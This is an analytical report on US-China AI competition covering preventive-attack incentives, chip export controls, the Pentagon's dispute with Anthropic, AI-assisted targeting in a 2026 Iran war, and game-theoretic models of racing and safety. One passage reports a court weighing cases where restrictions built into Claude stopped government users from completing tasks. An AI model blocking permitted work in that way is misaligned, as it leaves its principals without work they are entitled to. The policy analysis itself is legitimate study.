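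The figures in this table are invented:

| Case | $p$ | $q$ | $L$ | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 |
| Gradual gains | 0.5 | 0.05 | 40 | 1 |
| Abrupt gains | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 40 |
| Rival rebuilds quickly | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100 | 6 |
| Rival has important hidden sites | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 |

The risk of nuclear retaliation raises $C$. If the attacker would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, a 2% chance of one adds 20 to $C$. That is enough to rule out an attack in the starting case, but if gains are abrupt, the chance would have to exceed 4%. Leaders who thought domination as bad as nuclear war, and put the loss from each at 100, would accept a 15% chance of war even in the starting case. In the volume from RAND and Perry World House, Fearon argues that large nuclear arsenals will survive. If he is right, an attacker can't dismiss the risk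 of retaliation.

Weak attacks can be more attractive than strong ones. In the starting case, a covert operation with a 10% chance of success is worth 3 to the attacker, so it is worthwhile if the attacker loses 1 by carrying it out. A missile strike with a 50% chance of success is not worthwhile if the attacker loses 25. This fits the exercises Abecassis describes, in which steady low-level sabotage was common.

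Theft can make an attack less likely. If a trailing state can steal the leader's best models, it has less reason to fear domination, and both $q$ and $L$ fall. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing rivals' best models or disrupting their development. Better security at American companies would protect the American lead, but it could also make a desperate rival more likely to attack.

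### Who would attack, and what they would have to believe

Most of this debate casts China as the attacker because it is behind in AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework at RAND for judging the pressure on states to attack. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent one.

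The inequality suggests why, since a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and can be more confident about $q$ and $L$. It may also be able to use its AI to make an attack more effective. On this view, Beijing also has reason to fear a preventive attack, and the September proposal to strike Chinese data centres has probably added to that fear.

Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as the facts. The newsletter Import AI sees a dilemma in the RAND study, because explaining to policymakers how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to attack. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which reduces the danger for now. They also find it hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile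 crisis, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might lead a state to take a similar risk.

Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. Progress in 2026 mostly fits that picture, since China's best models remained within about nine months of the American ones. But the most advanced models also improved faster, and AI took over more of the research. If that continues, a nine-month gap could become much more alarming.

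### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

A blockade or war that stopped chip production would hurt the United States more than China in AI, because American export controls already limit China's access to the best chips. The effect would be slow, since existing chips would keep running. If new supplies stopped for 18 months, a developer whose compute had been doubling every nine months, the worldwide rate, would have a quarter of the compute it had expected. Stopping production would therefore do little to halt a project weeks from success, but it would greatly slow a developer whose lead depended on years of growth.

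Taiwan could become a flashpoint even if nobody meant to attack an AI programme. The United States is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight for the island. If Beijing blockaded Taiwan over sovereignty, Washington might interpret it as an attempt to cripple American AI and respond more forcefully than Beijing expected. Delaney adds that once fighting began over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less far-fetched. Taiwan's chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend the island, but also gives a state losing the AI race a reason to act against it.

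### Protecting the programme instead

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, relies on making an attack fail. The United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, keep up in AI development and learn as much as possible about China's programme. Both countries would formally promise not to attack each other's programmes. Mazarr argues that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could launch a successful first strike, and that MAIM does the opposite by making first strikes the basis of stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

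Hendrycks and Khoja take nearly the opposite view. They want each side's projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and warn that rivals could see extensive protection as a drastic escalation. For those who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not pursuing the highest level of cyber security. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

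Timing decides much of this dispute. In the starting case, an attack that costs 12 brings a net gain of 3. But suppose that by waiting six months the attacker would learn whether the danger is real. There is a three-in-eight chance that $q$ turns out to be 0.8, and otherwise it is zero, which gives the same average of 0.3. If the rival's defences improve a little in the meantime and $p$ falls to 0.3, an attack in the bad case is worth 24, for a net gain of 12. The average gain from waiting is

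$$\tfrac{3}{8} \times 12 = 4.5$$

so the attacker should wait, even though attacking now would also pay. If the defences improve so much that $p$ falls to 0.1, the later attack is worth only 8 and no longer covers its cost. The attacker then has to act now or give up the option.

Good protection discourages attacks once it is in place, but a rival that expects it may attack before it is ready. A government that wants to protect its AI industry would therefore be safer doing so early, while few people think dominance is close, than in the middle of a race. Mazarr's plan also has conflicting aims, because if China copied the concealment he recommends for the United States, Washington would lack the knowledge he wants it to have.

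## Building AI competition into national security plans

American security plans assume that the United States will stay ahead in AI and use that lead quickly. China plans to spread AI through its economy and armed forces while replacing foreign chips. Most other states have to plan for the possibility that another country could withhold the models or chips they use. The United States had its own supply problem in 2026 because its armed forces had come to rely on one company's model and took seven months to stop using it.

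### American plans

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which treats AI as a race the United States must win. The administration wants to build data centres faster, sell allies complete packages of American chips and models, and enforce chip controls more strictly, for example by checking where exported chips are. It also encourages American companies to release open-weight models so that other countries build on them instead of on Chinese models. This conflicts with protecting the American lead, since Chinese developers can also download the American models.

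The White House plan also calls for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies that would give it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. Without these agreements, the government might redirect compute too slowly to use much of America's sevenfold advantage in a short war.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. He ordered seven "pace-setting" projects, including drone swarms and AI agents that help plan and run battles, and wanted the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He judged that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he also told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

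The 30-day target is sensible if the American lead is only six to nine months, because each month of delay uses up between a ninth and a sixth of that lead. But installing a model is only a small part of adopting it, and a unit that gets a new model every month may never learn the weaknesses of any of them.

The sense of urgency in these plans comes from the intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that Beijing aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. That is a judgment about China's intentions. To forecast whether China will meet that goal, planners would also need evidence about chips, electricity and research, and some of that evidence suggests it will not.

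### The AI Force

On 19 September 2026, Donald Trump wrote on social media that he was forming an AI Force "much like I did [the] Space Force" (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump Announces New “AI Force”*). He gave few details about its mission, authority or place in the government (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*). Companies and officials began lobbying over what form it should take almost immediately.

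A new armed service needs an act of Congress. Congress created the Space Force in December 2019, 18 months after Trump told the Pentagon to set it up. On the same timetable, the AI Force would be created around March 2028, so planners should treat it as a proposal for now.

Hegseth announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands direct forces in operations, while the armed services recruit, train and equip them. A president can set up a combatant command without a new law, so this plan could affect operations much sooner than the AI Force could, although Congress still controls the money.

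### China's plans

In 2017, China's government published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a usage rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets fit Kyle Chan's view that Beijing wants AI as a practical tool. They also give local officials a reason to count installations regardless of whether they are useful.

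The People's Liberation Army uses the term "intelligentisation" for adding AI to forces that already have modern equipment and digital networks. Its main modernisation deadlines are 2027, the army's centenary, and 2035, when modernisation is supposed to be largely complete. Progress is hard to judge from outside. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its commanders have had far less chance than American ones to learn how AI fails in combat.

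In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, including chips, under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. American officials see such measures as preparation for military competition, while Beijing sees them as a defence against a supplier that has repeatedly changed what it will sell. Each new American restriction strengthens Beijing's argument inside China, even among companies that would prefer to buy from Nvidia.

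### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would use AI to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The government also plans to increase public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. But the country's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. British forces will probably get their best general-purpose models from American suppliers, and those suppliers or the US government could change the terms of supply.

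The EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. An EU defence ministry that wants limits on autonomous weapons therefore has to put them in its own contracts or rely on national and international law.

Singapore depends on both the United States and China for AI. Its data centres use American chips, and in November 2025 its national AI programme based a version of its South-East Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba can't take back weights that Singapore has already downloaded, though it could stop releasing new ones. Singapore's supply of models is therefore safer than Britain's when Britain buys access to a closed American model. Its supply of chips is less secure, and the United States tightened its rules on them in November 2026.

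### Four choices and what they cost

**Denying chips to rivals** limits which models they can train and how many copies they can run. But it also costs American companies sales, annoys the countries that chips pass through, and invites retaliation. China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, in April and October 2025, and suspended the October measures only after a truce with Washington.

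Protecting laboratories would make theft harder, but it would slow research and may drive away foreign-born staff. It would not restrict models that companies publish or that rivals develop themselves.

Adopting AI faster can add as much to a military lead as having better models. But commanders may then use a system before they understand its errors, or cut the time staff spend checking its output.

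**Building resilience** means paying for second suppliers, spare computing capacity and staff who can still do the work without AI. Ministers find this hard to defend in a budget because it looks wasteful until something fails. Of the four measures, only resilience helps whether the failure comes from an enemy, a supplier or the government's own decision.

Spending on one AI priority can undo progress on another. A government that moves every office onto the best available model adopts AI quickly but loses resilience. The Pentagon did roughly this with Claude.

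### Chip controls from 2022 to November 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, limiting how fast the chips could calculate and exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek used it to train its V3 model. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

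Under these rules, a Chinese company could still rent chips in another country without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

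The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100 chips}$$

That is far too few to train a leading model of late 2026 in a reasonable time, but it is still a useful amount of compute. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours for V3's main training, which 760 H100s could supply in about five months. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that operate as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent a few hundred chips from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running many copies of an existing one.

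The Commerce Department also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expects much closer scrutiny of sales to independent data centres abroad.

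*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, describes a split among American officials over how far to restrict foreign chip sales. It also describes a long federal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Planners should therefore allow for the rule changing again, as several earlier ones did.

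There is fairly good evidence that export controls on chips have slowed China's AI development. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, and its companies rent and smuggle American chips, which they would not do if Chinese ones were as good. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But China's models are only six to nine months behind America's, so having less compute has slowed it much less than the sevenfold gap would suggest.

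The controls have also encouraged China to replace American chips with its own, although Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of the chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Outsiders can't tell how much of Huawei's later growth came from American restrictions and how much from orders like these.

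Both effects can be real at different times. Suppose that the new rule removes a share $x$ of the compute available to Chinese developers, and that their total otherwise doubles every nine months. The rule then sets them back by

$$9 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1-x} \text{ months of growth}$$

| Share of compute lost | Setback |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 30% | 4.6 months |
| 50% | 9 months |

If losing foreign supply under export controls led China to invest more in its own chips, its compute might double every eight months instead of nine. After a 30% loss, China would take about 37 months to reach the level of compute it would have had without the controls, and after that it would have more than it would have had without them. The real figures are unknown, but the controls are more attractive to a government that thinks the next three years will be decisive than to one planning for the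 2040s.

The gap between models would probably grow by less than the setback in compute, because developers could give up their less important experiments first.

The new rule also formally removed the export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. This makes little difference to theft, because thieves would have ignored the licence requirement.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

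According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026), Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks. The armed forces used it for research and intelligence analysis, including through Maven, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

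On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used for foreign companies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The California court later observed that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as dangerous and the other as essential. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

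The Pentagon soon softened the order. A 6 March memo allowed exemptions for "mission-critical activities" that had no viable alternative, as The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview. The department wanted Mythos for its cyber security capabilities while arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

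Judges disagreed about the designation. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The court noted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had installed it and no technical means of enforcing its contract terms, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority gave weight to cases in which restrictions built into Claude had stopped government users from completing tasks. In October, seventeen former officials asked the appeals court to rehear the case.

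The argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight. Anthropic replied that it accepted this but knew its model's weaknesses better than its customers did. Whichever side is right, a clause permitting any lawful use settles only what a department may do with a model. The department still needs a replacement if the supplier refuses the clause, goes bankrupt or falls behind.

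The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, but the Korean site iNews24, citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products only in October because Claude was part of so many systems. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer.

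*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on a single model had been a mistake even without the dispute. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. The department now uses models from several companies. Cyber Command had prepared for this earlier. *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (Axios, 2026) says its systems can switch between models from any vendor or country, including open-source Chinese ones.

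The choice of model may matter less than how staff can use it. One official told Vincent that work they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, where the AI platform could not access email and users could not build agents. This is one person's impression, but a twelvefold difference would be far larger than any gain the Pentagon could get by switching between leading American models.

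### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the AI system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Commanders could hardly have managed that pace if their staff had assembled the information for each strike by hand. The campaign is the clearest public example of AI adding to a state's military power.

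A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

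Each suggested cause would need a different remedy. If the military's records still listed an old use of the building, a better model working from the same records might have made the same mistake. If officers ignored a warning, command failed. If analysts trusted a recommendation they had time to check, the military needs to change its training and procedures. Without the findings, nobody outside the government can say whether AI caused the mistake, contributed to it or played no part.

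The number of targets matters whichever explanation is right. If 1% of the entries on a target list are out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets a day hits one wrong place a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 hits ten. To keep the number of errors at one a day while striking 1,000 targets, planners have to cut the share of outdated entries to 0.1%.

Analysts can check targets carefully at this speed, but only if there are enough of them. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or about seven analysts working around the clock. Spending an hour on each would take about 42 analysts. These are small numbers for the American armed forces, so using AI to speed up targeting without adding staff to check the targets is a poor way to save money.

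The errors can also reduce the advantage that speed was meant to bring. After a strike like the one on Minab, allies may refuse to provide bases or share intelligence, and an enemy population may become more willing to keep fighting.

### Checking a plan against three futures

A plan may be sensible for the future its writers expect and fail in another. One way to test it is to ask what each part would be worth if the American lead held steady, if frontier-level models spread to rivals and small groups within weeks, or if one developer suddenly moved years ahead. For the American plan, the answers look roughly like this:

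| Part of the plan | Steady lead of six to nine months | Rapid diffusion | Abrupt jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Slow China's training and limit how much AI it can run | Limit only how many copies it can run | Could affect who gets there first, if in force for years beforehand |
| Laboratory security | Saves some months of the lead | Worth little once anyone can download an equal model | Worth most, since one theft could pass on years of progress |
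| New models within 30 days | Uses most of the lead | Keeps pace with rivals but creates no lead | Valuable only if the military can buy from the developer that made the jump |
| Several suppliers | Protects against a failure or a dispute | Easy to arrange, because many good models exist | Helps little if only one company has the new model |

The American plan works best if the United States keeps a steady lead, which is also the scenario that best fits the evidence from late 2026. If AI spread rapidly, the government would need to spend more on repairing software, screening DNA orders and training staff, because everyone it hoped to deter would have access to the same models. The Action Plan includes some of this defensive work. Hegseth's strategy is mainly about speed, which would be less of an advantage if rivals could move just as fast with the same tools.

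An abrupt jump in AI capability would expose the greatest weakness in national security plans. As of December 2026, the best publicly available model belongs to Anthropic, the only leading American developer that the Pentagon has barred. The ban does the armed forces little harm while several American companies have similarly capable models. If Anthropic made the jump, the American government would have to lift the ban, rely on exemptions or try to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Any of these could take weeks, while rivals decided how to respond. Britain would be in an even weaker position because it has no comparable power over an American company.

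## Modelling whether a race raises total risk

A race makes disaster more likely when cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning and its leaders think losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster. Formal models make this condition precise and help identify which facts matter. They also show why sensible measures, such as sharing information or making a technology a little safer, can backfire. They can't establish how likely a disaster is, because the modellers choose the numbers.

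### A game between two states

Suppose two equally capable states are each trying to be first to build a very powerful AI system. Each chooses to develop it carefully or hastily, without knowing what the other has chosen. If nothing goes wrong, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets $v$, a number between 0 and 1. A high $v$ means that losing is not much worse than winning. If the winner's system causes a disaster, both states get 0.

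A careful winner causes a disaster 5% of the time and a hasty one 25% of the time. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time. The average payoffs to one of the states are:

| Its own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $0.475 + 0.475v$ | $0.19 + 0.60v$ |
| Hasty | $0.60 + 0.19v$ | $0.375 + 0.375v$ |

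For example, a careful state facing a hasty rival wins 20% of the time and avoids disaster in 95% of those cases, which gives $0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$. The rival wins 80% of the time and avoids disaster in 75% of those cases, which gives $0.8 \times 0.75 \times v = 0.60v$.

If the rival is careful, care is the better choice when

$$0.475 + 0.475v > 0.60 + 0.19v, \quad \text{so} \quad v > \frac{0.125}{0.285} \approx 0.44$$

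If the rival is hasty, care is better when

$$0.19 + 0.60v > 0.375 + 0.375v, \quad \text{so} \quad v > \frac{0.185}{0.225} \approx 0.82$$

When $v$ is below 0.44, each state does better by being hasty whatever its rival does, even though both would gain if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At $v = 0.2$, each state gets 0.45 if both are hasty and 0.57 if both are careful. The race raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 25%, and if just one state is careful, the chance is still 21%.

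When $v$ is between 0.44 and 0.82, each state does best by matching the other, so both being careful and both rushing are stable outcomes. Which one results depends on trust. At $v = 0.6$, a state should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 52% likely to be careful too, and at $v = 0.5$ that threshold rises to 81%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind rather than a prisoner's dilemma. When $v$ is above 0.82, a state does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

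*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that the size of the possible disaster has no effect on the decision to race, because everyone suffers it equally and it cancels out of the comparison. The same happens in the two-state game if a careful winner is just as dangerous as a hasty one, and haste is then the better choice at any $v$ below 1. But if care does reduce the risk, the size of the disaster matters a great deal. With a payoff of −1 for disaster instead of 0, joint care is stable at every value of $v$, and when $v$ is above 0.64, care is the better choice whatever the rival does.

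### When a lead buys safety

The two states in this game are equally capable, so it can't show what a lead is worth. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of different ability. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team wins safely, where $e$ is the enmity between them.

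Suppose that the teams can see one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The leader can raise its safety until the two are equal:

$$s - \Delta = s(1 - e), \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

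With enmity $e = 1$, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. It needs a lead of 1 to be completely safe. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety, as doubling its lead would. Real leaders may be less cautious, since they can also use their lead to pursue weapons or profits.

In this model a team that is far behind can't win by gambling, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft, allows for a laggard that gets lucky. Two states gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or sometimes deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, $-e$ if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster.

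A laggard with little chance of winning gives up, and one that doesn't much mind losing waits. But a hostile laggard whose cruder technology might well work will gamble on it, and the leader may then hurry to finish first. If this laggard catches up, the risk falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A lead therefore improves safety only if the follower would rather lose than gamble. China's models are six to nine months behind, so if its leaders decided to race, China would be closer to the laggard whose technology might work than to the one with little chance of winning.

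Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may hold back, and above 20% the leader may too. Engineers who cut the risk from 21% to 16% would remove the states' reason to hold back, though cutting it to 2% would still lower the total risk. In the draft, they suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a large difference.

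### What rivals know, and how many there are

Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Range of ability ($\mu$) | Enmity ($e$) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | All abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
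| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that don't even know their own ability can't tell whether reducing safety would help, so they take fewer risks. When abilities are public, two closely matched teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. The last row is different because less hostile teams are careful even with a small lead, so seeing one another's abilities reassures them.

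More competitors usually add to the danger, as in the first two rows. The exception is a race in which ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. With $\mu = 10$ and $e = 1$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the choices and payoffs but added luck. If two states have performance $k_1$ and $k_2$, again ability minus safety, the first wins with probability

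$$\frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)}$$

where $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time when $m$ is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. Higher values usually bring more risk, because cutting corners is more likely to determine who wins. In the main example, public information is safer than private information when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Nobody has measured $m$ for AI.

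Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was accurate public evidence of a close race, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because there are too few of them and it is easy to pick cases that fit.

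Information has different effects when rivals can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research progresses at a fixed speed $g$. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

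If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable. If it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer stable. A small hazard may therefore be harder to control than a large one, because it gives neither firm enough reason to slow down.

Secrecy weakens restraint in this model. If a firm can hide its progress for $L$ months, it can gain $L(1 - g)$ months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. With $g = 0.5$, a firm that hides its progress for six months can gain a three-month lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace could reduce the danger, even in a race where publishing a ranking of everyone's abilities would increase it.

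### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two self-interested states might both choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state can race or pause. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, while one that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, and in a disaster both states lose $C$, which can be larger than the value of winning. Racing against an equally capable state that pauses raises a state's chance of winning, but by less when there is more uncertainty ($\sigma$) about what it takes to build superintelligence.

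For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Loser's payoff ($1 - W$) | Uncertainty ($\sigma$) | A joint pause is stable if $C$ is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if $C$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a state that considers disaster twice as bad as winning is good would pause if it trusted its rival to pause too. A state would pause regardless of what its rival did only if it considered disaster about nine times as bad as winning is good.

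A capability lead can reduce the risk from racing but also prevent a joint pause. Suppose that $C = 2$ and one state has a lead of 0.2, with the other values as in the first row. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because it would join the pause only if $C$ were above 3.6. It wins 38% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 6%. That is lower than the 15% from a race between equals but higher than the zero from a joint pause, which equal states could have reached by trusting each other.

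In the model, a "moratorium" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the benefits. Under a ban that nobody expected to end, neither state would get those benefits, so the thresholds would change.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. It shows little about what leaders in Beijing or Washington would now give up. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

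### What leakage does to the incentive to race

A state has less reason to race if its rival will soon have the winning system anyway. In the two-state game, suppose that the loser copies or steals the winner's system with probability $\ell$, and that the two then end up level, each with the average of 1 and $v$. If there is no disaster, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{winner: } 1 - \frac{\ell(1-v)}{2} \qquad \text{loser: } v + \frac{\ell(1-v)}{2}$$

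Since disaster pays 0, the loser's payoff divided by the winner's now plays the part of $v$, with the same thresholds of 0.44 and 0.82. Starting from $v = 0.2$, where haste was the better choice:

| Chance of a leak | Winner expects | Loser expects | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Haste is better |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Joint care and joint haste are both stable |
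| 90% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.88 | Care is better |

This works only if both states' systems leak. Suppose one state's systems always leak and its rival's never do. Winning is worth only 0.6 to the leaky state, but losing is still worth 0.2, so its ratio is 0.33 and it still does better by being hasty. The rival's ratio is 0.6, so it will match what it expects the leaky state to do and be hasty too. Most public accusations concern Chinese companies copying American models. Copying in one direction may reduce what the United States gains from winning without giving it a reason to slow down.

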